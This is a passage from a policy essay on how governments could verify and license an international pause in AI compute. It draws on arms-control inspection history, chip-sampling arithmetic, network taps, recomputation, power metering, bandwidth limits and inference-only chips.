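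Chips could also report their own location. In the design that Scher and Thiergart describe, a chip answers messages from servers around the world, and the delay in each reply sets a maximum distance between the chip and that server. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending its message is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The chip proves its identity with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in its place, so chips would first need better protection against tampering. Manufacturers could build the feature into new chips, or owners could add a second processor beside existing ones. Neither would be ready for the first count, so people would have to visit buildings and count the chips in person.

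### The missile inspectors of 1988

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. On 15 January 1988, President Reagan ordered the creation of an inspectorate, and the Defense Department set up the On-Site Inspection Agency 11 days later. The agency's official historian, Harahan (1993), described an initial staff of about 40 in temporary offices in Washington in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*. Planners expected to need 200 inspectors, 200 escorts for the visiting Soviet inspectors and 200 aircrew. The agency could grow quickly because the armed forces supplied most of its people, including missile officers and Russian speakers.

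In the months before the first inspections, American and Soviet officers held three rounds of talks and settled more than a hundred practical questions, including whether an inspector could carry a torch and a compass. From April the agency rehearsed at all 31 American sites, with its own staff playing the Soviet teams and speaking Russian. In May the two governments exchanged corrected versions of their missile lists.

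The treaty entered into force on 1 June and inspections began on 1 July. Over the next 60 days, American teams carried out 114 inspections covering 129 sites, and Soviet teams carried out 31. Together they recorded 7,681 missiles, launchers and other items.

But the count missed 72 SS-23 missiles. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that Moscow had declared 239 SS-23s and that inspectors monitored the destruction of every one. According to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997), Moscow had given 24 each to Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany two years before it signed the treaty, and Washington did not learn of this until 1990. Hyde (1990) recalled in *The SS-23 Issue*, a statement to Congress, that the news came out when the East Germans announced that March that they were destroying theirs.

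Moscow argued that it had broken no rule, because the transfers came before the treaty and the three countries had not joined it. Nearly a quarter of the known SS-23s were left out of the count, though no inspector had made a mistake. A government that expected a compute pause could keep chips out of the count in the same way, by selling or lending them to an ally. The baseline declaration should therefore also list every transfer of chips abroad in the previous two or three years.

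### The UN commission in Iraq

In 1991 inspectors in Iraq faced a government that had just lost a war and wanted to keep some of its weapons. UN Security Council Resolution 687, adopted on 3 April, gave Iraq 15 days to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its long-range missiles. The UN Secretary-General appointed a 21-member commission, UNSCOM, which borrowed inspectors from governments. It began its first chemical weapons inspection on 9 June, 67 days after the resolution.

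Iraq met the deadline with a false declaration. According to a UN chronology, it admitted to 53 long-range missiles and denied having any biological weapons programme. In March 1992 it admitted to another 89 missiles, so the original declaration had covered 37 percent of the 142 missiles it had now admitted to. It also revealed that it had secretly destroyed most of the undeclared weapons the previous summer, so inspectors had to try to confirm the destruction of weapons they had never seen.

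Iraq also obstructed the visits. In June 1991 Iraqi personnel fired warning shots to keep inspectors away from vehicles carrying uranium enrichment equipment. That September a team spent four days in a car park because officials would not let it leave with documents about the nuclear programme. The Council approved a plan for long-term monitoring in October 1991, but Iraq did not accept it for another two years.

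The biological weapons took longest to uncover. Iraq admitted to an offensive programme only in July 1995, 51 months after the resolution. Trade records had exposed it by showing that foreign suppliers had sold Iraq tens of tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have used. In August Hussein Kamel, the general responsible for the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had put biological agents into weapons, and handed over a large collection of papers that it said he had hidden on a chicken farm.

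The Iraqi case is partly encouraging for chip counting, because comparing purchases with declared stocks worked even against a hostile government. But the process took more than twice as long as the longest proposed pause.

### The chemical weapons mission in Syria

The OPCW reached Syria much faster. It had started planning for a mission there in 2012, according to *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria*, a review for the organisation (Trapp, 2015). Its governing council approved the mission on 27 September 2013, and a team was in Damascus by the beginning of October. Some of the team helped Syrian officials prepare their declaration. The UN planned for a joint mission of about 100 people. Because the country was at war, every OPCW employee who went was a volunteer.

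The council had set a deadline of 30 June 2014 for eliminating the entire programme. The last of the declared chemicals left the country a week before that date, but destroying them took longer. By September the OPCW had also confirmed the destruction of 13 production, mixing and filling facilities. Trapp called the mission a success, but found that 16 years of routine inspections had left the organisation with untested contingency plans and habits unsuited to an emergency.

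Syria had not declared everything. In April 2014, the OPCW sent a team to work on gaps in the declaration, and the team was still making visits at the end of 2015. Syria had declared 26 sites, but the UN's *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reports that more than 100 others might have been involved.

The inspectors made their breakthrough only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and a new government offered to cooperate. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in Syria, according to the Associated Press (*Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). They had gone there to draw up a "complete and accurate" inventory, more than 12 years after the first one (Guldogan, *UN hails major breakthrough in efforts to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons legacy*, 2026). The OPCW later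 confirmed that Syria had destroyed 42 aerial bombs, which Al-Monitor described as the first such destruction since 2014 (*Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026).

Inspectors in all three cases needed only months to begin checking what governments had declared. The undeclared weapons came to light through a change of government, a defector or years of work on trade records. Inspectors counting AI chips would have better records, since each chip has a serial number and few companies make them. But the chips are easy to move, since a truck can carry dozens of eight-chip servers. Inspectors should be able to confirm most of the declared chips within two years, but they could not rule out that a determined government had hidden some.

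### How many chips to check at each site

A large data centre may hold 100,000 chips, and inspectors do not need to look at every one. They can pick serial numbers at random from the declared list, ask to see those chips and test whether they are genuine. If 1 percent of the chips are missing or have been swapped for dummies, each check has a 99 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that 299 checks in a row all find nothing is 0.99^299, or about 5 percent. The chance of finding at least one bad chip is therefore:

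1 − 0.99^299 ≈ 0.95

The number of checks depends mainly on how small a shortfall the inspectors want to detect, and hardly at all on the size of the site. They need 59 checks to find a 5 percent shortfall with the same probability, and about 3,000 to find one of 0.1 percent. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 1 percent shortfall is 1,000 chips. If those were H100s, they could reach the 2025 draft agreement's upper training limit in about a month, so the inspectors might well want the larger sample at the biggest sites.

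The inspectors have to choose the serial numbers themselves, on the spot, because an owner who knew them in advance could make sure those chips were in place. They also need to check more than the labels, for example by switching a chip on and giving it a short calculation that a cheaper chip could not finish as quickly.

Inspectors who only sample from the list cannot find chips that the owner left off it. To find those, they would have to choose random positions in the building and check whether the chips there are on the list. This would expose extra chips at a declared site, but not chips in an undeclared building or in an ally's territory.

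### How many inspectors the count would take

No public register gives the number of sites, so this estimate assumes that governments declare 400 large sites, with at least 5,000 AI chips each, and 3,000 smaller ones. At each large site, inspectors make 299 checks from the list and 299 from the floor. If two people need ten minutes for each check, the 598 checks take about 25 inspector-days of eight hours. A team of ten, the size used under the INF Treaty, could finish them in three days and have about five inspector-days left for seals and cameras. Travel, preparation and the report take another three days. Each smaller site gets a team of four for one day, plus two days for everything else.

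| | Large sites | Smaller sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 400 | 3,000 |
| Team size | 10 | 4 |
| Days per visit | 6 (3 on site) | 3 (1 on site) |
| Inspector-days per site | 60 | 12 |
| Random checks per site | 598 | About 90 |
| Total inspector-days | 24,000 | 36,000 |
| Inspectors needed to finish in six months, at 100 working days each | 240 | 360 |

The result for large sites is close to the Americans' pace in 1988, when they covered 129 sites in 60 days. At that pace, 400 sites would have taken them about six months. The host countries would need about as many escorts as there are inspectors. If each check took 30 minutes instead of 10, the large sites would need 440 inspectors.

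Smaller sites would take more work than large ones and give a weaker result. Ninety checks from the list would find a 1 percent shortfall only about 60 percent of the time. Governments could reduce this work by ordering owners of small clusters to send their switched-off chips to central warehouses, where one team could count and seal thousands at once. Bringing existing chips together is one of the measures that Scher and Thiergart say governments need to start early.

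### National staff or an international corps

The inspectors could be officials on loan from the two governments or employees of a new international body. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used a database at Uppsala University to study 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015 in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*. Treaties between two countries relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time. Treaties among many countries used inspectors from an international institution 47.4 percent of the time, about ten times as often as two-country treaties did. International inspectors also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight to nine times as much.

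Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members would need a new organisation modelled on the OPCW. It would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing patterns. Its inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely and other sites when the data looked unusual. Unusual data would trigger some inspections automatically, because governments are often unwilling to accuse an ally of a great power.

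The analysis came out of a two-day workshop, and its percentages show what negotiators chose, which is not necessarily what worked best. For a pause that starts with two countries, the same figures support mutual inspection, and so does the need for speed. The missile agency took its inspectors from the armed forces, UNSCOM borrowed them and the OPCW sent people it already employed, so none of the three had to recruit a corps from scratch. American and Chinese teams would also have a strong motive to search each other's sites thoroughly.

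Inspectors borrowed from national governments may also work for their own intelligence services. In the autumn of 1997 Iraq expelled the Americans working for UNSCOM, and in early 1999 American officials acknowledged that the United States had used the commission as cover for spying on Iraq. Malaysia or Brazil would have reason to worry about Chinese or American teams in their data centres, and might accept international staff more readily.

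Pay could be a problem for an international body. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also say the OPCW has lost expertise because it limits employment to seven years. Neither problem should delay the first count, which needs people who understand data centres more than it needs AI researchers. Even at $500,000 each, 240 inspectors would cost $120 million a year, about what American officials in 1988 expected the missile agency to cost annually (without adjusting for inflation).

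The two governments could begin with national teams while the preparatory commission hires international staff. The new staff could train by joining the national teams on their visits, then take over the visits, starting with those in third countries. This would cause little delay if both governments had drawn up lists of suitable people before the pause.

### Military and commercial secrets

The most serious objection to inspections is that they expose secrets. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors have to see enough to detect cheating, but what they see may also help their government attack the country they are inspecting. If no arrangement can satisfy both sides, they will not agree to a limit, even when both would be better off with one.

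The objection applies strongly to AI. A list of a country's largest data centres, with floor plans and power connections, would help an attacker choose targets. An engineer walking through a data centre could learn how a rival connects its chips, which companies treat as a trade secret. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements. They assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a future treaty might have to cover that work too.

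Even a working inspectorate can run into disputes over what it may examine. In March 1990, after almost two years of inspections, the Soviet Union would not let Americans X-ray three missile containers at its Votkinsk plant. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that Secretary of State James Baker protested personally to the Soviet foreign minister. Inspections under the INF Treaty continued until 2001.

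One reply is that a count requires much less access than most inspections, because inspectors need to see chips and serial numbers but not software, trained models or customers' data. The hosts could cover screens and cabling, and the two governments could agree on what equipment inspectors may carry, as they did in 1988. Harack and colleagues also advise governments to keep AI hardware away from sensitive sites where they can. If chips eventually report their own location, they may need to reveal only the general area.

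Unlike a permanent limit, a pause also offers a way around this problem. Switched-off chips can be moved, and their working memory loses its contents without power. An army could remove the chips from a secret site itself and deliver them to a sealed warehouse, without letting foreign inspectors onto the site. Inspectors would use the sales records to check that it had handed over the right number.

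This would not help with the 1 to 10 percent of chips that stay on. Inspectors would have to check what those chips were doing, perhaps with network taps, which copy the data passing between the chips. A military user would have far more to hide from these checks. Harack and colleagues think that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today, but could be after a few years of intense work. Until then, the simplest rule would be to allow chips to run only at sites inspectors can enter. An intelligence agency would then have to either open its site to inspectors or hand over its chips.

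## Checking what the remaining computers are used for

The 1 to 10 percent of AI chips that stay on during the pause would be harder to check than the ones in sealed cabinets, because most chips that run AI models can also train them, as MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report points out. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the group behind the 2025 draft agreement.)

Training and inference use much the same arithmetic. To answer a question, a chip passes it through the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Training starts with the same step, but the chip then works backwards to find how each weight should change, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats the process.

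The line between training and inference has also blurred. Developers now improve many models by having them attempt problems repeatedly, then adjusting the weights to favour the attempts that succeeded. The attempts are inference and can take up most of the computing, so a rule that allowed all inference would permit much of this training.

Even so, such a rule could be a useful stopgap. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a government could enforce a temporary pause by requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference. The plan in *The Closing Window* (2026) also permits inference on existing models, on the grounds that they are not catastrophically dangerous. It would require monitoring of more dangerous models while they run, even on small clusters. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that models may be close to that level of danger.

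The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists many claims about AI that governments might want to check, including the properties of a training run, the results of safety tests and the uses of a finished model. During a pause, inspectors could concentrate on whether each site runs only approved models for declared users.

### Methods that are ready on the first day

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for advanced technology. They add that governments could shut chips down in an emergency, but consider this too costly as a normal policy. A compute pause would shut down at least 90 percent of the chips, leaving far fewer to check. If governments gathered the chips still running into 40 of the 400 large sites assumed for the count, ten resident inspectors at each site would come to 400 people.

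*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Inspectors living near a data centre could watch who enters, which cables the staff connect and which servers they replace. They could also sit beside an engineer and read the code of a running job, but operators would accept this only rarely because it would expose trade secrets.

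Inspectors could also rely on the people who work there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by the research institute RAND, describes six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. Three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies. The other three use network taps, security features inside chips, and sensors such as power meters.

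Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple, and both have precedents. They are less sure how well these methods work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If 50 people know about a secret training run and each has a 2 percent chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one of them reports it is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. A government that let only ten very loyal people know could bring that chance close to zero.

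Money and protection would help whistleblowers come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher proposes this as a model for AI, and adds that governments could offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The US and Chinese governments could both announce such a programme in the first week of a pause. It would probably work less well in China, where the state can put far more pressure on relatives who stay behind.

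### How the technical checks would work together

A hypothetical data centre has 10,000 H100 chips and permission to run two models, one for hospitals and one for a bank. The operator secretly uses 1,000 of the chips to train a new model. At the rate used earlier for the draft agreement, that run would reach the upper training limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days.

The operator has to keep a log of every job, with the model, the input, the chips and the times. Inspectors install network taps on the cables between the chips. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes how taps could provide evidence without revealing secrets. Each tap turns the data into a hash, a short code that identifies the data. Anyone with the original data can compute the same hash, but nobody can recover the data from the hash. The inspectors receive only the signed hashes,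 and the operator keeps the data.

Later the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random and ask for the data behind them. The operator can't substitute a record of some harmless job, because its hash would not match. The data go into a small computing cluster that sits inside the monitored site and has no connection to the outside. This cluster repeats the declared job and compares the results, a check known as recomputation. It reports the result in a form both sides have agreed on, such as "matches" or "does not match".

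For inference, recomputation means giving the same question to the same model and comparing the answers. Chips may round numbers differently, so the check has to allow for small differences. For a permitted training run, the operator saves copies of the model at regular intervals. The cluster starts from one copy, repeats the training steps on the declared data and checks whether the result matches the next copy.

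In the example, a tenth of the work is illegal, and the operator has to pass it off as work for the hospitals or the bank. If the records are all about the same size and recomputation always exposes a false one, a random check has a 90 percent chance of missing the secret run. Over 29 days, one check a day would catch it with a probability of:

1 − 0.9^29 ≈ 0.95

Cankaya plans for far more checks than this, with software screening millions of jobs a day.

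Taps miss work that a chip does without sending data over the monitored cables. Power meters can help inspectors detect it. The 10,000 chips would use about 336 megawatt-hours a day at full load, counting cooling and other equipment. Suppose the inspectors estimate from their recomputed samples that all the declared jobs should need 250 megawatt-hours, but the meter shows 320. The extra 70 megawatt-hours would run about 2,000 chips all day. Baker and colleagues call this kind of calculation compute accounting.

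Monitoring power use works only as well as inspectors can predict how much power a job should take. If their predictions are off by 5 percent of full load, 500 chips could run undetected. Those chips would reach the upper training limit in about two months.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest using the meters to recheck approved jobs. An inspector would read a job's code once while recording its power use, and afterwards would need only the meter to see whether the pattern still fits. They warn that power patterns alone are weak evidence when a state is willing to make its training less efficient.

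The last check limits the data that can pass between groups of chips. Chips that train one model together must keep exchanging gradients, the long lists of changes to the weights, which are far larger than text answers. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing the chips into pods of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and a very slow connection to the outside.

Exchanging gradients during training takes far more bandwidth than sending text. For a model with 100 billion weights, one full exchange of gradients is about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A connection limited to one megabyte a second could carry well over 100,000 words of text a second, but would need more than two days for that one exchange. A training run with 10,000 exchanges would take over 60 years. Compressing the gradients a hundredfold would cut this to less than eight months, so the inspectors would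 have to tighten the limit as training methods improved.

A single pod of 128 H100s could still reach the upper limit in about seven and a half months, and the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP in just over two days. Bandwidth limits can prevent a very large training run, but inspectors would need recomputation to find smaller runs.

Even so, Scher and Thiergart think bandwidth limits may be among the most effective options if governments need verification soon. Inspectors would need suitable network equipment, cameras and access to the building, but no access to the operator's code. The main drawback is that the slow connection might rule out legitimate services that handle images or video.

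### Equipment that neither side has to trust

If either China or the United States made the chip that checks American data centres, the other would not trust it. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which each government works with all its domestic companies, one side to cheat and the other to steal secrets. He therefore avoids any digital part that both sides would have to trust. Several very simple devices from different supply chains compute each hash, and the two sides compare the results. The operator also receives a copy of everything the tap sends out, so it can check that no secrets are leaving.

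Guards, cameras and random inspections protect the equipment. Cankaya doesn't expect seals or tamper-proof boxes to stop a major power for long without these measures. An attacker could also build a replica of the system and practise on it in secret.

The cheater's need for secrecy helps the inspectors. A government that wants to stay in the agreement has to avoid detection every time it cheats, whereas an open attacker can try any number of times. The inspectors can therefore accept some chance of missing each violation, as long as the consequences of getting caught are serious enough.

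False alarms may cause more trouble in practice. A mismatch could come from fraud, a software error or a single bit that flipped by chance. The agreement would soon collapse if the inspectors treated every mismatch as a violation, but if they routinely excused mismatches, a cheater could blame its own on a malfunction. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on a series of investigative steps. Each step would reveal a little more, and the series would end in a finding of error or intent. The two sides would also have to run the system to learn which errors are normal, and that could easily take several months of a pause.

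### The published time estimates

The main studies differ in what they think governments would build and how soon it would be ready.

| Source | Estimate | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart, inspections and chip registers | Less than 1 year | Strong political will and access to sites |
| Scher and Thiergart, secure processor beside each existing chip | 1 to 2 years to develop, then about 1 year to produce and fit | Both sides trust the processor and its tamper-proof case |
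| Scher and Thiergart, the same functions inside new AI chips | 3 to 5 years | Manufacturers redesign their chips |
| Harack and colleagues | "Within a few years" | Serious effort, special hardware in data centres and a data centre that both sides have verified |
| Baker and colleagues | No date | Progress on a list of unsolved research problems |
| Cankaya | Weeks or months to deploy | Parts already on the market and guarded sites |

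Cankaya's figure is a design requirement, not a forecast. He wants a system that governments could install that quickly, so he rules out anything that needs new chips. He also wants it to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent.

The secure processor would sit next to an AI chip in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. They estimate that production and fitting would take another year, for a total of two or three years. Even if work began on the first day of a pause, the processors would be ready too late for most of it. Fitting might go faster if only a tenth of the chips were running. The work still depends on both governments accepting the design.

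Baker and colleagues did not set a date because several basic problems remain open. These include showing, from the data passing between chips, that a cluster did only the work its operator declared, detecting code written to fool recomputation, and building clusters that both sides can physically secure. The team found plausible ways to address every problem it identified, but expects that states could get around the hardware checks until researchers make substantial progress.

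The estimates seem to be in years of serious work, which governments have not yet begun. Two years after Scher and Thiergart published theirs in November 2024, nobody has a secure processor ready to install in the world's data centres. In Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI risk company Gladstone AI, said the technology needed to be confident that China had stopped does not exist today.

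How good the monitoring technology has to be depends on how much cheating would matter. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus in 2026 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. That is at least 400 times the chip time in the earlier example of a thousand H100s running for a month. A rough system of meters and cameras should detect computing on that scale. Fithian also said that China as a whole has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

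His argument is strongest for runs that would advance the frontier. The draft agreement's limits are much lower because better methods keep reducing the compute a given model needs. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds that mutual restraint works only if each country can respond in time to the other's secret advance. For a pause of one to two years, inspectors could reasonably start with checks that catch only the largest runs, then work down to smaller ones.

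### The pilots of 2026

Amodo, a British hardware firm, has begun to build parts of such a system. According to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the firm is putting network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and checking the chips' work by recomputing it. It uses DiFR, a method for comparing inference results despite rounding differences. It is also studying power use and memory wipes, which would show that a chip's memory holds no hidden data.

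Lucid Computing, a start-up, is testing verification methods on racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, a group whose job is to break the system, has the final say over the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. This is valuable because companies that sell verification equipment have an interest in favorable results.

Amodo says both projects are still under way and reports no measurements of how often the checks succeed. Testing on one rack is also very different from checking a data centre with 100,000 chips when a government is trying to cheat. The pilots show that engineers can assemble the pieces, but they don't yet show that the pieces would withstand a serious attack.

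The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, gathered about 40 people in Berkeley to plan the next steps. They mostly agreed on a basic design in which the operator would declare its work and inspectors would check it using devices outside the chips and a cluster that let very little data out. They found the field short of people and money, and they knew of almost no researchers in mainland China preparing verification methods for a treaty.

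That gap could delay a pause more than any engineering problem. Chinese officials would have little reason to trust a system that only Americans and Europeans had designed and tested, and might well insist on starting over. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. A joint test at one data centre in each country would be a practical way to do so.

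### Two nuclear precedents

The United States and the Soviet Union ran a joint test of this kind in 1988. A 1974 treaty limited their underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it. American officials suspected the Soviets of exceeding the limit, and seismic readings from abroad were too imprecise to settle the question. At the December 1987 Washington summit, the two governments agreed to measure one explosion at each other's test site.

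Teams visited the sites in January 1988, and the two foreign ministers signed the detailed agreement in Moscow at the end of May. The Joint Verification Experiment took place in Nevada on 17 August and at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The Americans lowered a cable into the ground near the bomb and measured the size of the explosion by how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. The Soviets preferred seismic instruments, and the two sides used both methods.

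The experiment took about nine months from summit to second explosion. The Americans did not have to invent the cable, because they had already used it on many of their own tests, and both sides wanted only one number from the measurement. Even so, they did not sign new verification rules until June 1990. The treaty entered into force that December, 27 months after the second explosion and after the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test.

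The Trilateral Initiative was much less successful. In September 1996, the United States, Russia and the IAEA began to work out how inspectors could check plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons. The inspectors had to confirm that a sealed container held weapons material without learning anything about the weapon's design.

Engineers solved this with an information barrier. Detectors measured the radiation from a container, and a computer in a closed box compared the readings with agreed values. For plutonium, it checked whether the metal was present, was weapons-grade and exceeded a set amount. The inspectors saw only a green or red light. American scientists showed Russian visitors a prototype in 2000, and lawyers drafted a model agreement. But the initiative ended in 2002, and neither country ever put its weapons material under the system. Russian engineers didn't demonstrate their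 own version until 2009.

Recomputation is technically closer to the Trilateral Initiative, because in both a computer examines secret data and reveals only an agreed answer. The initiative produced a workable design for checking nuclear material in six years, but neither the United States nor Russia agreed to use it. The leaders who had backed the project had left office by the time it ended, and nothing required their successors to make a decision.

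Amodo names the 1988 experiment as a model for work on AI. That experiment had a fixed date, the attention of both leaders and a treaty pending its result, and a compute pause would create similar pressure. The closest equivalent would be a test of bandwidth limits and power meters, which use fairly ordinary equipment and measure simple quantities. The United States and China could plausibly complete one within a year, and sooner if they had agreed on the plan before the pause.

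### Chips that can run models but not train them

Inspectors could avoid most of these checks if the chips still running could not train models. More than two dozen researchers proposed this "hardwired pause" in an October 2026 working paper. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead, and governments would phase out the old chips as the new ones became available. The pause could then last about ten years while people kept using existing AI models.

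Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and co-author, told Nautilus that such a chip would restrict some operations needed for training. It could also block any model that had not passed agreed safety tests. Today's inference chips are less restrictive. MIRI mentions Groq's products and Etched's Sohu chip, which would probably be inefficient for training, though a determined state might still be able to train models on them.

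Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, point to a type of chip with one approved model built permanently into it. The Canadian company Taalas unveiled a chip with a built-in model, the HC1, in February 2026. It contains Meta's small language model Llama 3.1 8B, with the weights fixed in the silicon, according to AI Central's *Hardwired*. Taalas says the chip produces about 17,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, many times more than an Nvidia H200. Independent tests had not confirmed this when AI Central wrote about it.

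Large chipmakers are taking the idea seriously. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, said on 6 August that it would buy Taalas, according to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026). Apart from small adjustments, changing a chip's model means making a new chip. This is a serious commercial drawback while developers release better models every few months, but it would matter much less during a pause, because nobody would be training new frontier models.

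It is unclear whether factories could make enough of these chips in one to two years. Taalas says it can turn a finished model into a chip in about two months, but its first product, the HC1, took more than two years to develop and holds only 8 billion weights. At that density, a model with a trillion weights would fill 125 chips. Larger versions would need new designs, which factories would then have to produce in large numbers.

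A compute pause would reduce the number of chips needed, since at most a tenth of today's compute would stay on. Hardwired chips for a few small models, such as those hospitals use, could perhaps be in use before a two-year pause ended. Programmable chips that cannot train seem much less likely to be ready. Their designers would have to prove that no government could undo the restriction, and Scher and Thiergart allow three to five years for similar secure AI chips.

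Governments would also have to stop factories from making ordinary AI chips alongside the new ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers this feasible because the supply chain is narrow. In the worst case, governments could halt production altogether. That would be a sensible precaution during a pause, since most existing chips would be idle.

The proposal is more useful for the period after a short pause than for the pause itself. Fithian acknowledged that inference-only chips would take time to produce and that governments would have to control the old chips until they were available. In the English version of their article, in Mint, he and his co-authors add that the plan depends on a sufficiently complete chip census and strict monitoring of factories. They also warn that the few companies with approved models could become privileged monopolists.

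### Checking limits on research

Even without large training runs, researchers could find ways to train models with less compute. The same number of chips would then produce more capable AI when the pause ended. The 2025 draft agreement would therefore also ban some research. Scher catalogued 28 mechanisms for verifying such a ban, though he notes that a few are not verification in the usual sense.

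Eight of the mechanisms are meant to find or deter secret projects. They include whistleblower programmes, intelligence work, search warrants and sting operations. Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves, such as former frontier developers, which could host resident auditors or submit their research plans for approval. Another five check how declared chips are used, for example by reviewing training code for new methods. The last three are meant to keep dangerous models, algorithms and data from spreading.

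Scher thinks governments could easily start using whistleblowers, interviews, traditional intelligence and signed statements from employees, but checks on how chips are used would need much more research. For declared organisations, he favours automated methods, such as an AI system that reads a company's code and reports only suspected violations. Inspectors would have to check that the system reads all the code and that nobody has tricked it.

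Small experiments are the hardest to check for. Scher cites a study which found that developers made about half of the technical advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s use about 11 kilowatts, as much as four or five electric kettles. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

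Researchers need bigger clusters to learn whether an idea works at a larger scale, and many ideas don't. Fairly few people can advance the frontier, probably tens of thousands at most. Scher informally guesses that a legal ban would reduce frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law. He calls the figure speculative.

But he also expects AI systems to do a growing share of the research. A secret project would then need fewer human experts, so there would be fewer potential whistleblowers. It might need only chips and a copy of a capable model.

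For a pause of one to two years, the drawbacks of the strictest of these measures would probably outweigh the benefits. Putting auditors and monitoring software in every laboratory would take much of the available time, and a government could use the same tools to suppress legitimate research or watch its critics. Governments could instead require the few dozen most advanced developers to keep complete records and report new training methods confidentially. They would then have to lower the training limits as methods improved. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given model to a third, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 3 × 10^23 to hold capabilities at the same level.

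## Licensing AI developers and large training runs

Inspectors can establish who holds the chips and what is running on them, but a licensing authority would have to decide which developers may use them and for what. Developers would need its permission in advance, whereas most AI laws passed so far let them proceed and have the authorities intervene afterwards.

A pause would need licences well before it ended. The 2025 draft agreement requires approval for medium-sized training runs, so an authority would have to decide on applications while frontier training was still paused. It could gain experience on these smaller runs, then raise the limit on size when governments were ready to restart larger ones.

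### What a licence would cover

An early proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), suggested licensing the release of frontier models and possibly their development. Gregory Smith, a policy analyst at RAND, gave the idea more detail in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024). He divided the work into three stages, which are assembling a cluster of chips, training a model and releasing it. A government could require one licence for all three stages or a separate licence for each. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers.

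Smith argued that requiring a licence only for release would come too late, because a foreign government could steal a model while it was still in training. A model can also do damage before any customer has used it. The training licence matters most for a pause, because the pause is meant to stop training.

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, proposed specific thresholds for a similar scheme in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. The scheme would require licences for training runs above 10^25 FLOP and for data centres that can do more than 10^17 operations a second, the capacity of about 100 H100 chips. A third licence would cover applications built on a licensed model. By contrast, the reporting order that President Biden signed in October 2023 covered only clusters of about 100,000 H100s or more.

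The limits for training runs differ just as widely. A Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require federal testing before the release of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The table's last column gives the time 10,000 H100s would need to reach each limit at the rate used earlier.

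| Proposal or rule | What happens above the limit | Limit for one training run | Time for 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 draft agreement, lower limit | Approval and monitoring | 10^22 FLOP | 42 minutes |
| 2025 draft agreement, upper limit | Ban | 10^24 FLOP | 3 days |
| ControlAI | Training licence | 10^25 FLOP | 29 days |
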